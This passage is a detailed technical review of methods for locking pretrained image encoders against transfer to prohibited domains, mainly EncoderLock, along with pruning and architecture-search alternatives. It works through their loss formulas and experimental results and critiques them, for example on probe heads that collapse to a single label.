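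Their explanation is that a partial update breaks the connections between the selected weights. Training adjusts these weights together, so one change can make up for another. For example, a feature might add two signals that are (1, 1) for authorised images and (1, 0) for prohibited ones. If the lock adds 2 to the first signal's weight and subtracts 2 from the second's, the feature stays the same for authorised images but rises by 2 for prohibited ones. If the lock makes only one of these changes, the feature shifts by 2 for authorised images.

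This weakens the case that the score is what protects the authorised domain. The selected weights evidently matter to that domain, at least in combination, so much of the protection must come from the training that follows, which directly penalises errors there. It also means that an owner who finds a lock too damaging would be safer running fewer rounds than undoing some of the changes, because the weights can then adjust to one another.

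### Removing weights

Before EncoderLock, some of its developers had tried to restrict transfer by pruning weights, which means setting them to zero (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2024, *Non-transferable Pruning*). They assumed a stronger attacker, who has the model's weights and can fine-tune all of them.

In an initial test, deleting many of the smallest weights from a ResNet-18 trained on USPS made it less useful for other digit datasets, but also badly damaged its accuracy on USPS. Deleting only a few sometimes improved transfer. The owner therefore has to consider both the permitted and prohibited domains when choosing which weights to prune.

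Their training loss has three parts. The first is the error on authorised images, and the second rewards error on prohibited images up to a ceiling, much as in NTL. The third, the Fisher term, deals with the weakness that lets a new head undo NTL:

Fisher term = γ × (distance of the class averages from their common centre) / (distance of individual images from their own class average)

Both distances are sums over the prohibited images' feature vectors, and γ sets the term's weight in the loss. Reducing the term moves the average feature vectors of the 3s and the 7s closer together and spreads out the vectors of individual 3s and 7s. Unlike NTL's distance measure, the term acts on the classes within the prohibited domain.

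A head can sometimes separate two classes even when the Fisher term is at its minimum. Suppose the 3s have feature values of −1 and 1 and the 7s have values of −3 and 3. Both classes average zero, so the Fisher term is zero, its lowest possible value. A linear head cannot separate them, but a head with a hidden layer can learn that values further than 2 from zero are 7s. Ding, Su and colleagues prove that there is a network that minimises the term and makes two classes indistinguishable, but not that every network with a minimal term does so.

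The pruning uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way of splitting a hard optimisation problem into easier ones. It keeps a second copy of the weights and repeats three steps:

1. Train the weights to reduce the loss, with a penalty for straying from the copy.
2. Update the copy from the trained weights, shrinking every value towards zero by a fixed amount and setting those smaller than that amount to exactly zero. If the amount is 0.1, a value of 0.8 becomes 0.7 and a value of 0.05 becomes 0.
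3. Add the remaining difference between weights and copy to a running total, which pushes them closer together in the next pass.

By default, the process can remove up to 99% of the weights. EncoderLock, by comparison, changes less than 1%.

Ding, Su and colleagues also introduced a measure that covers attackers with different amounts of data. They fine-tune the protected model on larger and larger samples of prohibited images, and train a model with random starting weights on the same samples. They then plot both accuracies against the logarithm of the sample size and take the area between the curves:

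SLC-AUC = ∫ (accuracy from the protected model − accuracy from scratch) d(log sample size)

SLC-AUC stands for "area under the sample-wise learning curve". It is positive if an attacker does better starting from the protected model than training from scratch, and negative if the attacker does worse. It is more informative than a test at one sample size, but a single number may not show that a model helps attackers who have few images and hinders those who have many.

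Across twenty pairs of digit datasets with VGG-11, the values average about 1.04 for NTL, 1.27 for CUTI and −0.40 for pruning. The paper's abstract gives −0.54 for pruning but doesn't specify which pairs that figure covers. Four of the twenty pruning values were positive. By far the largest were 0.50 and 0.51, for transfer between SVHN and Synthetic Digits in each direction. With ResNet-18, only the value for transfer from Synthetic Digits to SVHN remained positive.

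With MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited, attackers had 10% of the data and tried three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. The table shows the best accuracy they reached.

| Protection | New final layer, encoder frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NTL | 79% | 79% |
| CUTI | 73% | 96% |
| Non-transferable pruning | 28% | 32% |

CUTI's accuracy with a new final layer ranged from 7% to 73% depending on the learning rate, so a defender who tested only one rate could easily have called it secure. Pruning resisted transfer at all three learning rates, though 28% accuracy is still clearly above chance. EncoderLock's 8.5% on the same pair was for probing only.

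Pruning worked less well on photographs. With ImageNette authorised and ImageWoof, a set of ten dog breeds, prohibited, accuracy on the dogs fell to 43.7%, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on them directly. Authorised accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.7%. With the roles swapped, authorised accuracy on the dogs fell from 64.8% to 58.6%, and the model still scored 68.7% on ImageNette. The method was also weaker on encoders trained without labels. After pruning, two of these still visibly grouped prohibited images by class, which is a concern because many general-purpose encoders are trained this way.

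Pruning may not work by reducing the network's capacity, as Ding, Su and colleagues suggest it does. Pruned weights can become nonzero again during full fine-tuning unless they are held at zero. If they do, the damage would come from a poor starting point. Ding, Su and colleagues also did not measure performance on admissible domains, which seems likely to suffer when an owner prunes most of an encoder. *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) has a suitable design for checking this. It prunes large pretrained vision models with data from one task and then tests them on several others.

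### Choosing the architecture

An attacker who fine-tunes a model can overwrite its weights but usually keeps its architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections. In *ArchLock*, Zhou, Ren and Xu (2024) therefore looked for architectures that perform well on the authorised task and poorly on others.

They searched two public benchmarks that list the accuracy of thousands of small networks on several tasks. In NAS-Bench-201, each network repeats a block with six connections, and each connection has one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The search keeps a population of architectures, repeatedly picks a strong one, changes it slightly and adds the result. An architecture's fitness is:

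fitness = rank on other tasks − 2 × rank on the authorised task

Rank 1 is best, so the fittest architectures come near the top on the authorised task and near the bottom on the others.

Training every candidate architecture would take too long, so a small network predicts which of two will do better on a task, given a vector describing that task. It learns from comparisons decided by a majority of seven quick measurements, none of which needs a trained network. If the owner doesn't know which tasks to block, the search generates ten task vectors similar to the authorised task's vector.

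Zhou and colleagues report reducing transferability by up to about 30% on NAS-Bench-201 and 50% on TransNAS-Bench-101. These figures refer to an architecture's percentile rank, and accuracy changes much less. The table shows the NAS-Bench-201 results with CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, as the authorised task. ImageNet-16-120 contains tiny versions of photographs from 120 ImageNet classes.

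| Search | CIFAR-100 (authorised) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-16-120 | Average percentile on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised task only | 73.25% | 91.18% | 46.50% | 99.9 |
| Other tasks unknown | 71.18% | 89.69% | 41.47% | 87.8 |
| Other tasks known | 71.23% | 89.07% | 37.27% | 68.7 |

Even when the search was given the other tasks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about two points, the same as on the authorised task. Many architectures in the benchmark have similar accuracies, so a small loss drops a network below thousands of others in the ranking. Someone who wants a working classifier will care more about the 89% accuracy than the rank, though Zhou and colleagues argue that the lower rank makes the model unattractive to attackers.

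The benchmark scores also come from networks trained on each task, so they measure how well an architecture can learn a task, not how useful a pretrained encoder's features are for it. And because the owner must choose the architecture before training, this method cannot lock an existing encoder.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) avoids that last problem by changing the architecture of a finished model. It replaces some of the model's layers with deep stacks of smaller ones and trains them to reproduce the original behaviour. The new layers make fine-tuning unstable and require much more memory and computation to train than to run. This could deter someone from retraining the encoder, but for permitted tasks as well as prohibited ones. It should also do little to prevent probing, which doesn't involve training the encoder's layers.

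## Changing the weights against a head that is retrained each round

After selecting which weights may change, EncoderLock chooses their new values. The supervised version, for owners with labelled prohibited images, uses a loss that compares the errors on the two domains. It measures error on the prohibited domain through a head. Because an attacker will train a new head, Ding and colleagues also train a new one in every round.

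### The supervised loss

The loss is:

L = L_S + log(1 + α · L_S / L_T)

L_S and L_T are again the errors on authorised and prohibited images. The error here is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the head assigns to the correct label. All logarithms are natural. Ding and colleagues set the constant α to 1,000, and it is unrelated to the α in NTL. The second term falls when the prohibited error rises or the authorised error falls.

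Suppose L_S is 0.02, so that α · L_S is 20. If the prohibited head is accurate, with L_T at 0.1, the second term is log(201), or 5.30. A head that guesses gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, so L_T is log(10), or 2.303, and the second term drops to 2.27.

The slope of the second term shows how strongly the loss rewards a further increase in L_T. It is easiest to derive after splitting the logarithm:

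log(1 + α · L_S / L_T) = log(L_T + α · L_S) − log(L_T)

Differentiating with respect to L_T gives:

slope = 1 / (L_T + α · L_S) − 1 / L_T = −α · L_S / (L_T · (L_T + α · L_S))

A simpler loss, L_S − L_T, would subtract the prohibited error directly, so its slope with respect to L_T would always be −1. The table compares the two losses with L_S at 0.02 and α at 1,000.

| L_T | Second term | Slope of the second term | Slope when subtracting L_T |
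|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.30 | −9.95 | −1 |
| 1 | 3.04 | −0.95 | −1 |
| 2.303 (guessing) | 2.27 | −0.39 | −1 |
| 10 | 1.10 | −0.07 | −1 |

EncoderLock's loss pushes L_T up about ten times as hard as subtraction does while the prohibited head is accurate, and much less once the head performs at chance. The weaker push is sensible because an error above 2.303 means the head is confidently wrong, which an attacker can correct by training a new head. Raising L_T from 2.303 to 10 reduces EncoderLock's loss by only 1.17, whereas it would reduce the subtraction loss by 7.70. The second term of EncoderLock's loss also can't fall below zero, so the loss doesn't need a ceiling like NTL's.

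The two losses also treat the authorised domain differently. Suppose a change to the encoder doubles both errors, the authorised one from 0.02 to 0.04 and the prohibited one from 2.303 to 4.606. Their ratio stays the same, so EncoderLock's loss rises by 0.02 and training would reject the change. With subtraction, the loss would fall by 2.28 and training would accept the change, even though the prohibited head was already at chance.

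Ding and colleagues chose the ratio for a similar reason. They argue that earlier losses, whose penalty depends only on the prohibited domain, become unstable when the two errors differ greatly in size. An encoder that already works well on authorised images has a very small L_S, which a large penalty can easily outweigh.

### The choice of α

With MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited, Ding and colleagues varied α and found that every value they tried kept accuracy on MNIST at its original level. They credit the logarithm for this, and the formula supports them. When α · L_S is much larger than L_T, the second term is approximately:

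log(α) + log(L_S) − log(L_T)

In this range α only adds a constant, which has no effect on training. Halving the authorised error then improves the training objective as much as doubling the prohibited error.

Lower values of α do matter, because they weaken the pressure on the prohibited domain. The table gives the slope with L_S at 0.02.

| α | Slope at L_T = 0.1 | Slope at L_T = 2.303 |
|---|---|---|
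| 1 | −1.67 | −0.004 |
| 10 | −6.67 | −0.035 |
| 1,000 | −9.95 | −0.39 |
| 100,000 | −10.00 | −0.43 |

With α at 1, the slope is almost zero once the prohibited head is guessing. With α at 1,000, it is about 90% of its maximum magnitude, so a larger α would add little. However, this depends on the authorised error, L_S. If L_S were 0.0001, the slope at the guessing level would be only −0.02 with α at 1,000. An owner whose encoder makes almost no errors on authorised images may therefore need a higher α.

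### The min-max problem

L_T depends on both the encoder and the head. If the head stayed fixed, training could raise L_T just by changing the encoder so that this particular head mislabels images. Training a new head would then undo the increase, as happened with NTL.

Ding and colleagues therefore state the task as a min-max problem:

min over φ, max over θ_T, of L(φ, θ_S, θ_T), with at most M weights of the encoder changed

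Here φ stands for the encoder's weights, θ_S for those of the authorised head and θ_T for those of the prohibited head. The encoder should minimise the loss against the prohibited head that maximises it. Since the loss rises when L_T falls, that head is the one with the lowest error on prohibited images. Finding it is ordinary probing, so the prohibited head represents a competent attacker.

An exact solution would give strong protection. With ten equally common classes, the best head has an average error of at most 2.303, because it can always ignore the features and guess. If L_S stays at 0.02, the second term's minimum is 2.27, which it reaches only if no head can do better than guessing.

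But nobody can search every possible head, so EncoderLock approximates the inner problem by training one head per round. The published algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Select N weights by their gradient ratio and add them to the set.
2. Adjust all the weights in the set to reduce the loss.
3. Give a new prohibited head random weights, and train it on labelled prohibited images with the encoder frozen.
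4. Measure that head's accuracy on separate prohibited images.
5. Stop if the accuracy is below a chosen target. Otherwise start the next round, using the new head to calculate L_T.

The algorithm doesn't specify which head to use in the first round, but it is presumably a probe trained on the unlocked encoder. In the conference slides, the prohibited head changes each round while the authorised head stays fixed, so the owner's existing classifier for authorised images should still work with the locked encoder.

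The algorithm also stops if the changes exceed the budget of N × R weights, but this can't happen before the rounds run out. In practice, a run ends when it reaches either the target accuracy or the last round.

### Limits of training against one head at a time

Training an encoder against one head at a time may not make it resist all of them at once. Suppose a feature is 0 for every prohibited 3 and 1 for every prohibited 8. The encoder can make the current head misclassify the digits by swapping these values. The next head learns the swapped values, and the encoder can make it fail by swapping them back. The digits remain perfectly separable throughout. Endless swapping seems unlikely in a real encoder, where every change must also preserve performance on the authorised images, but the algorithm doesn't rule it out. Keeping several past heads and training against all of them would make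 this harder.

Research on text has shown that a training head's accuracy can be misleading. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders on tweets while trying to hide the author's race, gender or age group. An opposing classifier was trained to recover the hidden attribute, and the encoder learned to defeat it. In one case the opposing classifier's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance for two equally common groups. A new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the same data, reached 56.0%, and it reached 59.7% on tweets not used in the original training. Across four combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached between 56.0% and 63.1%.

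EncoderLock partly avoids this problem by measuring success with a new head in every round. However, Elazar and Goldberg reset their opposing classifier at regular intervals and saw no improvement. Wider classifiers, heavier penalties and several opponents at once helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also recovered attributes with a separate probe after this kind of training, and suggests the opposing classifier's limited capacity as one possible reason. Immunisation, which changes a model so that later harmful training goes badly, has a similar weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that existing methods overfit to the attacker simulated during training.

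These results mean that success against the heads used in training is weak evidence of success against other heads. They don't show that EncoderLock fails, because the text encoders had to hide a signal spread through ordinary language, and their adversaries trained alongside them instead of starting afresh and training fully in each round. Ding and colleagues don't compare EncoderLock with a version trained against one fixed head, so it is also unclear how much the fresh heads contribute to its results.

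### Training cost

Retraining the head takes up much of the computing time. The table gives the average times that Ding and colleagues measured on one NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics processor. The last column is calculated on the assumption that these times are for one round and that a run uses all 100 rounds.

| Encoder and domains | Selecting weights | Adjusting weights | Training a new head | 100 rounds |
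|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST to USPS | 0.8 s | 5.9 s | 2.3 s | 15 minutes |
| VGG-11, MNIST to USPS | 0.8 s | 8.7 s | 8.8 s | 30 minutes |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette to military vehicles | 1.5 s | 59.2 s | 53.1 s | 3.2 hours |

These totals fit the reported overall range of 0.1 to 6 hours. The time for a new VGG-11 head varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.1 seconds. The owner locks the encoder only once, and the locked encoder runs as fast as the original. By comparison, training the Facebook vision transformer that they also locked took about 2.6 days on 16 processors, or roughly 1,000 processor hours.

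### Average results on digits

Ding and colleagues made a separate lock for each of the twenty pairings of the five digit datasets, using both VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They probed each lock with the usual tenth of the training images. In the table, the relative drops are the ranges they report across the five authorised domains. For each authorised domain, the prohibited drop is an average over the four datasets paired with it. The other columns are averages calculated from their accuracies for all twenty pairs. Chance accuracy is 10%.

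| Encoder | Authorised relative drop | Prohibited relative drop | Prohibited accuracy before | Prohibited accuracy after | Retained skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.21–3.53% | 64–79% | 81.4% | 20.4% | 14% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.28–1.65% | 72–86% | 76.5% | 14.5% | 7% |

The authorised figures contain small errors. Those for VGG-11 are differences in percentage points, and the largest relative drop is 3.75%. The 0.28% figure for ResNet-18 should be 0.36%, based on the underlying accuracies. Neither correction changes the overall result: the lock removed most of the probes' skill on prohibited digits and reduced it only slightly on authorised ones. Some locks were much weaker than the averages suggest, mostly for pairs of datasets that look alike.

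An attacker may have more than a tenth of the prohibited images, so Ding and colleagues increased the share of training data in steps up to the whole set. Accuracy on the prohibited domain remained low, although the protection weakened slightly. This suggests that some class information survived that a head can learn to use when given enough examples.

They also compared the locked VGG-11 encoder with a model that an attacker trains from scratch on the prohibited images, using three pairs: MNIST to USPS, USPS to MNIST, and MNIST-M to USPS. Accuracy on the authorised domain fell by at most 0.25%. In all three cases the probe was less accurate than the model trained from scratch, which met their definition of security. The probe also converged sooner, but this may only be because it learned to give every image the same answer.

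### Sixteen head designs

The main digit results use each network's default head, but an attacker can choose another. Ding and colleagues tested sixteen heads on a VGG-11 encoder, with MNIST authorised and USPS prohibited. One was a linear head with about 250,000 weights. The others had two to four layers, with hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units, and the largest had 136 million weights.

All sixteen reached between 99.09% and 99.36% accuracy on the authorised domain, and none exceeded 17.89% on the prohibited domain. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that training against fresh heads makes the lock robust to other designs.

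The individual scores are odd, however. Sixteen very different heads produced only four accuracies on USPS: 17.89%, 13.15%, 9.87% and 8.47%. Each equals the share of a single digit in the 2,007-image test set, according to the digit counts Stanford publishes.

| Accuracy | Correct answers | Digit with exactly that many test images | Number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.89% | 359 | 0 | 12 |
| 13.15% | 264 | 1 | 2 |
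| 9.87% | 198 | 2 | 1 |
| 8.47% | 170 | 6 | 1 |

Each image accounts for about 0.05 percentage points, so an accuracy with two decimal places is enough to identify the exact number of correct answers. Sixteen exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The obvious explanation is that each head gave every image the same label, with twelve heads choosing 0, two choosing 1, and the other two choosing 2 and 6. The predictions would confirm this, but the paper reports only accuracies.

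The pattern also appears in the main results. VGG-11's accuracy is 8.47% for MNIST to USPS, matching the share of 6s, and 11.35% for USPS to MNIST, matching the share of 1s in the MNIST test set (1,135 of 10,000). Many other pairs have accuracies that don't match any single digit's share, so not every head collapsed to one answer.

On USPS, a head that has learned nothing can score 17.89% by always answering 0, so that is a better baseline than 10%. A score of 8.47% doesn't show a stronger lock than 17.89% if both heads ignore the image and output different digits. VGG-11's standard head has three layers with 4,096 hidden units, and that design scored 8.47% in the main results but 17.89% in the head test, probably because the training runs differed.

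### Missing information or a failed probe

If a head always gives the same answer, the lock may have removed the class information. When the feature vectors contain no information about the digit, the best a head can do is learn how common each digit is and always predict the most common one. A large head might also memorise its training images, but Ding and colleagues stop training when performance has not improved for a while, which would normally prevent this.

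The same result can occur when the features still contain the information but training fails to use it. Suppose a feature is 100.00 for every 3 and 100.02 for every 7. The digits are perfectly separable, but the gap is tiny compared with the values. To favour the correct digit by odds of about seven to one, a linear head would need a weight of about 200 on this feature and a constant of about −20,002 to cancel the shared value. An optimiser that changes each parameter by about 0.001 per step would need around 200,000 steps for the weight alone, and far more for the constant. Training would probably stop long before then, leaving a head that gives almost the same output for every image. Some other locks slow probes down on purpose.

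The good results on MNIST don't rule out this explanation. They show that the training recipe works on authorised features, but the lock may have given prohibited features a very different scale.

In the USPS training set, 1,194 of the 7,291 images are 0s, more than for any other digit. A head that had learned only the class frequencies should therefore always answer 0, as twelve of the sixteen did. A random tenth of the set contains about 119 zeros, 73 twos and 66 sixes, so 2 or 6 was very unlikely to be the most common digit in an attacker's sample. The heads that always answered 2 and 6 apparently hadn't learned even the frequencies, which suggests that their training failed. This doesn't prove that the features still contained usable information, because training can also fail on features that contain none.

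Other evidence favours a real loss of information. Ding and colleagues made t-SNE plots for MNIST-M to USPS, which place similar vectors near each other on a flat map. USPS digits still formed groups after NTL and CUTI, but very little grouping remained after the supervised lock. A conference slide calls this "latent space collapse". Because t-SNE works from distances between vectors, a large value shared by every image wouldn't hide the groups. But a few features that vary greatly for reasons unrelated to the digit could dominate those distances and hide differences elsewhere. The plots also cover a different pair of datasets from the head test.

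A head that fails to train could also end the locking process early. Each round ends by measuring the accuracy of a single new head, and a low score can stop the process even if the encoder isn't locked. With up to 100 rounds, there are many chances for this to happen. Training several heads in different ways before stopping, and using the best score, would reduce this risk.

A fairly simple test could distinguish the two explanations. The tester would first standardise every feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the probe's training images. In the example, 100.00 and 100.02 would become −1 and 1 if the two digits were equally common. A weight of 2 would then be enough to separate them with the same odds.

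The tester would then use classifiers that don't depend on gradual training. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the label of the most similar training image. Least squares gives the weights of a linear classifier by direct calculation, so a poor learning rate or an early stop can't spoil them. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) uses a related check on image classifiers trained with other methods to stop relying on misleading cues. It applies a linear probe and a classifier that picks the nearest class average to the frozen features. The cues were still about as readable as in ordinary models, even where the classifiers' own predictions had improved.

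If either classifier scored well above 17.89% on the locked encoder's USPS features, that would mean the original heads had failed to train and the class information was still available. An attacker could then undo much of the lock by standardising the features, which the threat model allows. If both classifiers stayed near 17.89% with the whole training set but did well on the unlocked encoder, the information would be much more likely to be gone. Small improvements would need repeated runs to interpret. Ding and colleagues have released their code, so others could run this test on the same sixteen-head setup.

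## Locking without labels or without any prohibited images

The supervised lock needs labelled prohibited images, which an owner may not have. Ding and colleagues therefore built a version of EncoderLock for each of three levels of access to the prohibited domain:

- **Labelled images.** The owner uses the supervised lock.
- **Unlabelled images.** The owner has pictures from the prohibited domain but doesn't know their classes. The "unsupervised" lock replaces the classification error with a contrastive loss, which needs no labels.
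- **Only a theme.** The owner has a text description, some keywords or a few reference pictures. The "zero-shot" lock generates pictures of the theme and then treats them as unlabelled images.

### Contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, make two altered copies of each picture by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. They train the encoder to give similar vectors to copies of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to copies of different pictures. A linear head on an encoder trained this way reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels. So an encoder that learns to tell individual pictures apart also learns much of what separates their classes.

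EncoderLock tries to reverse this for prohibited images. Its contrastive loss compares each image in a batch with an altered copy of itself and with altered copies of the others:

L_cont = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log( sim(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ) / Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ) )

Here N is the number of images in the batch, zᵢ is the feature vector of image i scaled to length 1, and z̃ᵢ is the vector of its altered copy. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The fraction is the matching copy's share of the total similarity.

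Suppose the batch has four images. If each image has a similarity of 1 to its own copy and 0 to the other three, the share is 1 and the loss is zero. If all the vectors point in the same direction, every similarity is 1, the share is 1/4, and the loss is log(4), or 1.386.

Ding and colleagues calculate this loss separately for authorised images (S) and prohibited images (T), and put the two into the log-ratio from the supervised lock:

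log(1 + α · L_cont,S / L_cont,T)

Raising the contrastive loss on prohibited images reduces this term and makes a tank's vector as similar to an armoured carrier's as to that of another copy of the same tank. If every prohibited image ends up with the same vector, no head can tell the classes apart.

The unlabelled lock uses a much smaller α than the supervised lock's 1,000. Ding and colleagues say they chose 1 after comparing several values, but their list of settings gives 10. A smaller α makes sense because the contrastive losses on the two domains are probably similar in size, whereas the supervised error on authorised images is close to zero.

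### How class information can survive

Because the contrastive loss doesn't involve a prohibited head, the lock can't overfit to one, and the owner doesn't have to retrain one each round. But the lock can still fail against some heads, contrary to Ding and colleagues' conclusion that this version is "always robust to different downstream heads". For example, suppose every prohibited 3 has the vector (1, 0) and every prohibited 7 has the vector (2, 0). The loss treats them as completely merged because the vectors all point in the same direction. But if the encoder returns vectors at their original length, a linear head can separate the digits with a boundary at 1.5.

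The loss can also rise a long way before the classes mix. Suppose a batch has 100 images, ten of each digit. If all images of the same digit share one direction and different digits are perpendicular, the digits are perfectly separable, but the loss is already log(10), or 2.303, which is half its value when all the images merge completely, log(100). Merging the digits would raise the loss further, but a lock that stops partway could leave clear clusters.

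Ding and colleagues saw a similar pattern with MNIST authorised and MNIST-M prohibited. They plotted the MNIST-M features after 0, 10, 30 and 50 rounds. The digits became harder to distinguish, but some small clusters of the same digit remained. Ding and colleagues suggest that a new head can use these clusters.

The choice of alterations may matter too. Chen and colleagues found that different crops of a picture tend to have similar colours, so an encoder can match them by colour alone unless training also distorts the colours. If a lock is trained with only weak colour changes, the encoder could make prohibited pictures hard to match by discarding colour, while keeping the shapes that distinguish a tank from a truck. *Probe-Me-Not* lists cropping, colour changes and blurring as possible alterations but doesn't test how strong they need to be.

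### The missing exponential

The loss printed in *Probe-Me-Not* differs from the usual one. According to *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025), modern work usually adopts a version that divides each similarity by a constant τ, called the temperature. It then takes the exponential of each result before calculating the share. In the notation above, and ignoring a small difference in which pairs it counts, the loss for one image is:

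−log( exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, z̃ⱼ) / τ) )

Both published versions of *Probe-Me-Not* omit the exponential and the temperature from the formula. Without the exponential, which would make every term positive, a negative cosine similarity can produce a negative share, which has no logarithm. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 avoid this problem because their last encoder layers turn negative values into zeros. A vision transformer's features usually include negative numbers, so the printed formula could fail with that architecture.

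Omitting the exponential also makes the loss less sensitive. Suppose each image in a batch of 100 has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.5 to each of the others. The table shows what the lock would gain by merging these images completely, with τ at 0.1, α at 10 and both domains starting at the same loss.

| Version | Prohibited loss before | Prohibited loss after merger | Fall in the log-ratio term |
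|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 4.03 | 4.61 | 0.12 |
| Usual | 1.03 | 4.61 | 1.22 |

With the printed formula, the images count as nearly merged from the start, so merging them yields only a tenth of the reward. The formula may be an abbreviation, because the lock worked on a vision transformer, which suggests that the code contains the exponential. Anyone reproducing the method can check the released code.

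### Results on digits

Ding and colleagues repeated the digit experiments without the prohibited labels. The table compares the two versions of the lock across all twenty pairs of datasets. The relative drops are the ranges they report across the five authorised domains, and the other columns are averages calculated from their accuracies.

| Encoder | Lock | Authorised accuracy | Prohibited accuracy | Prohibited relative drop | Retained skill |
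|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | None | 97.1% | 81.4% | – | 100% |
| VGG-11 | With labels | 95.3% | 20.4% | 64–79% | 14% |
| VGG-11 | Without labels | 96.5% | 37.9% | 27–75% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 95.5% | 76.5% | – | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | With labels | 94.6% | 14.5% | 72–86% | 7% |
| ResNet-18 | Without labels | 94.4% | 25.5% | 62–73% | 23% |

Without labels, the lock leaves an attacker with roughly three times as much skill as it does with them. It still works much better than the older methods, which used labels. On the nine VGG-11 pairs that Ding and colleagues used to compare methods, a new head averaged 28.2% accuracy on the prohibited domain after the unlabelled lock, less than half its average after NTL or CUTI.

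The weakest result was for VGG-11 with Synthetic Digits authorised, where the relative drop averaged 26.74% and ranged from 7% when USPS was prohibited to 62% when MNIST-M was. The supervised lock averaged 64.13% in the same setting. With ResNet-18, the average for the same authorised domain was 65.80%, so the choice of dataset can't fully explain the weak result.

The number of changed weights doesn't explain the difference either. If the reported shares refer to the whole network, locking without labels changed about 24,000 weights on average in VGG-11 and 26,000 in ResNet-18.

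Ding and colleagues say that the unlabelled lock preserves authorised accuracy better, because its loss rewards the encoder for keeping authorised images distinct. This holds for VGG-11, where accuracy on SVHN rose from 94.04% to 94.33%, but not for ResNet-18, where the unlabelled lock was slightly worse on average.

The unlabelled lock also takes longer to build than the supervised lock, even though it trains no heads. With ResNet-18 and full-size photographs, adjusting the weights took 455 seconds for the unlabelled lock and 59 seconds for the supervised one. If 455 seconds is the time for one round, 100 rounds would take nearly 13 hours. Ding and colleagues report training times of at most six hours, so they probably used fewer rounds for photographs.

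### Turning a description into pictures

An owner who has only a theme must first create a substitute for the prohibited images. Ding and colleagues do this in five steps:

1. Give the theme to a language model, GPT-4, which writes ten prompts describing different examples of it.
2. Feed the prompts to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, to make 1,000 pictures in total.
3. Run the pictures through a pretrained image encoder and measure how similar the pictures from each prompt are to those from every other prompt.
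4. Give the similarity scores to GPT-4, which rewrites the prompts whose pictures are too much alike.
5. Generate new pictures and repeat until every pair of prompts has a low score or the scores stop falling.

The owner then builds the unlabelled lock, using the final set of pictures as the prohibited domain.

In one example, the prompts for an antique cannon and a futuristic tank had a similarity of 0.3, apparently because both produced pictures with a gun barrel. GPT-4 changed the prompts to an artillery system and combat vehicles, and the similarity fell to 0.02.

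The rewriting is meant to make the pictures cover the whole theme, but the scores measure only how varied the pictures are. Ten unrelated pictures would score very well even if none had anything to do with the military. The procedure does not compare the pictures with real images of military vehicles, since it is designed for an owner who has none.

### The military-vehicle experiment

Ding and colleagues ran the military-vehicle test on ResNet-18 at all three levels of access and measured accuracy on real photographs in every case. For the theme-only lock, they compared GPT-4's rewritten prompts with its first prompts and with a list written by military enthusiasts.

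| What the owner used | Prohibited accuracy | Authorised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 60.55% | 96.59% |
| Labelled images | 11.48% | 94.17% |
| Unlabelled images | 18.34% | 93.43% |
| Theme, rewritten prompts | 23.69% | 92.86% |
| Theme, GPT-4's first prompts | 38.61% | Above 92.86% |
| Theme, hand-written prompts | 41.81% | Above 92.86% |

The paper doesn't state the authorised accuracy for the last two locks, but says that the rewritten prompts harmed it most. All five locks reduced accuracy on video-game weapons more than on ordinary vehicles or animals.

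With the rewritten prompts and no real photographs of military vehicles, the lock still removed 61% of the probe's accuracy, compared with 70% for the lock that used real unlabelled photographs. The lock with rewritten prompts lowered accuracy on the authorised domain by 3.7 percentage points.

The poor result for the hand-written prompts is harder to explain. All ten describe equipment that could plausibly appear in the test photographs, such as a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and self-propelled artillery. The rewritten prompts produced a far stronger lock, even though they include a deep-sea explorer, a surveillance plane and a command centre. Ding and colleagues say that the hand-written prompts and GPT-4's first prompts were too narrow to describe the whole domain.

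Another possibility is that varied pictures damage the encoder more widely. To make a submarine, an aircraft and a room full of screens look alike, training has to suppress many kinds of feature, including some that help tell tanks from trucks. The lower authorised accuracy fits this explanation. A lock built from equally varied pictures with no military content, such as kitchens, beaches and musical instruments, would test it. If accuracy on military vehicles fell nearly as far, the military theme would have contributed little. Ding and colleagues didn't run this test. They also report only one list of prompts of each kind, so luck in the wording could also explain part of the gap.

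Ding and colleagues used GradCAM, which produces a heat map, to see which parts of a picture influenced the result. On a photograph of a tank, the unlocked encoder relied mainly on the gun barrel. After the lock with hand-written prompts, it still used the barrel and the roof. The locks with GPT-4's prompts strongly affected a green area in a photograph of a springer spaniel, and Ding and colleagues suspect this is connected to camouflage. This is only one photograph, but if most of the generated vehicles are green, the lock may target greenery as well as weapons.

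### Noise and picture quality

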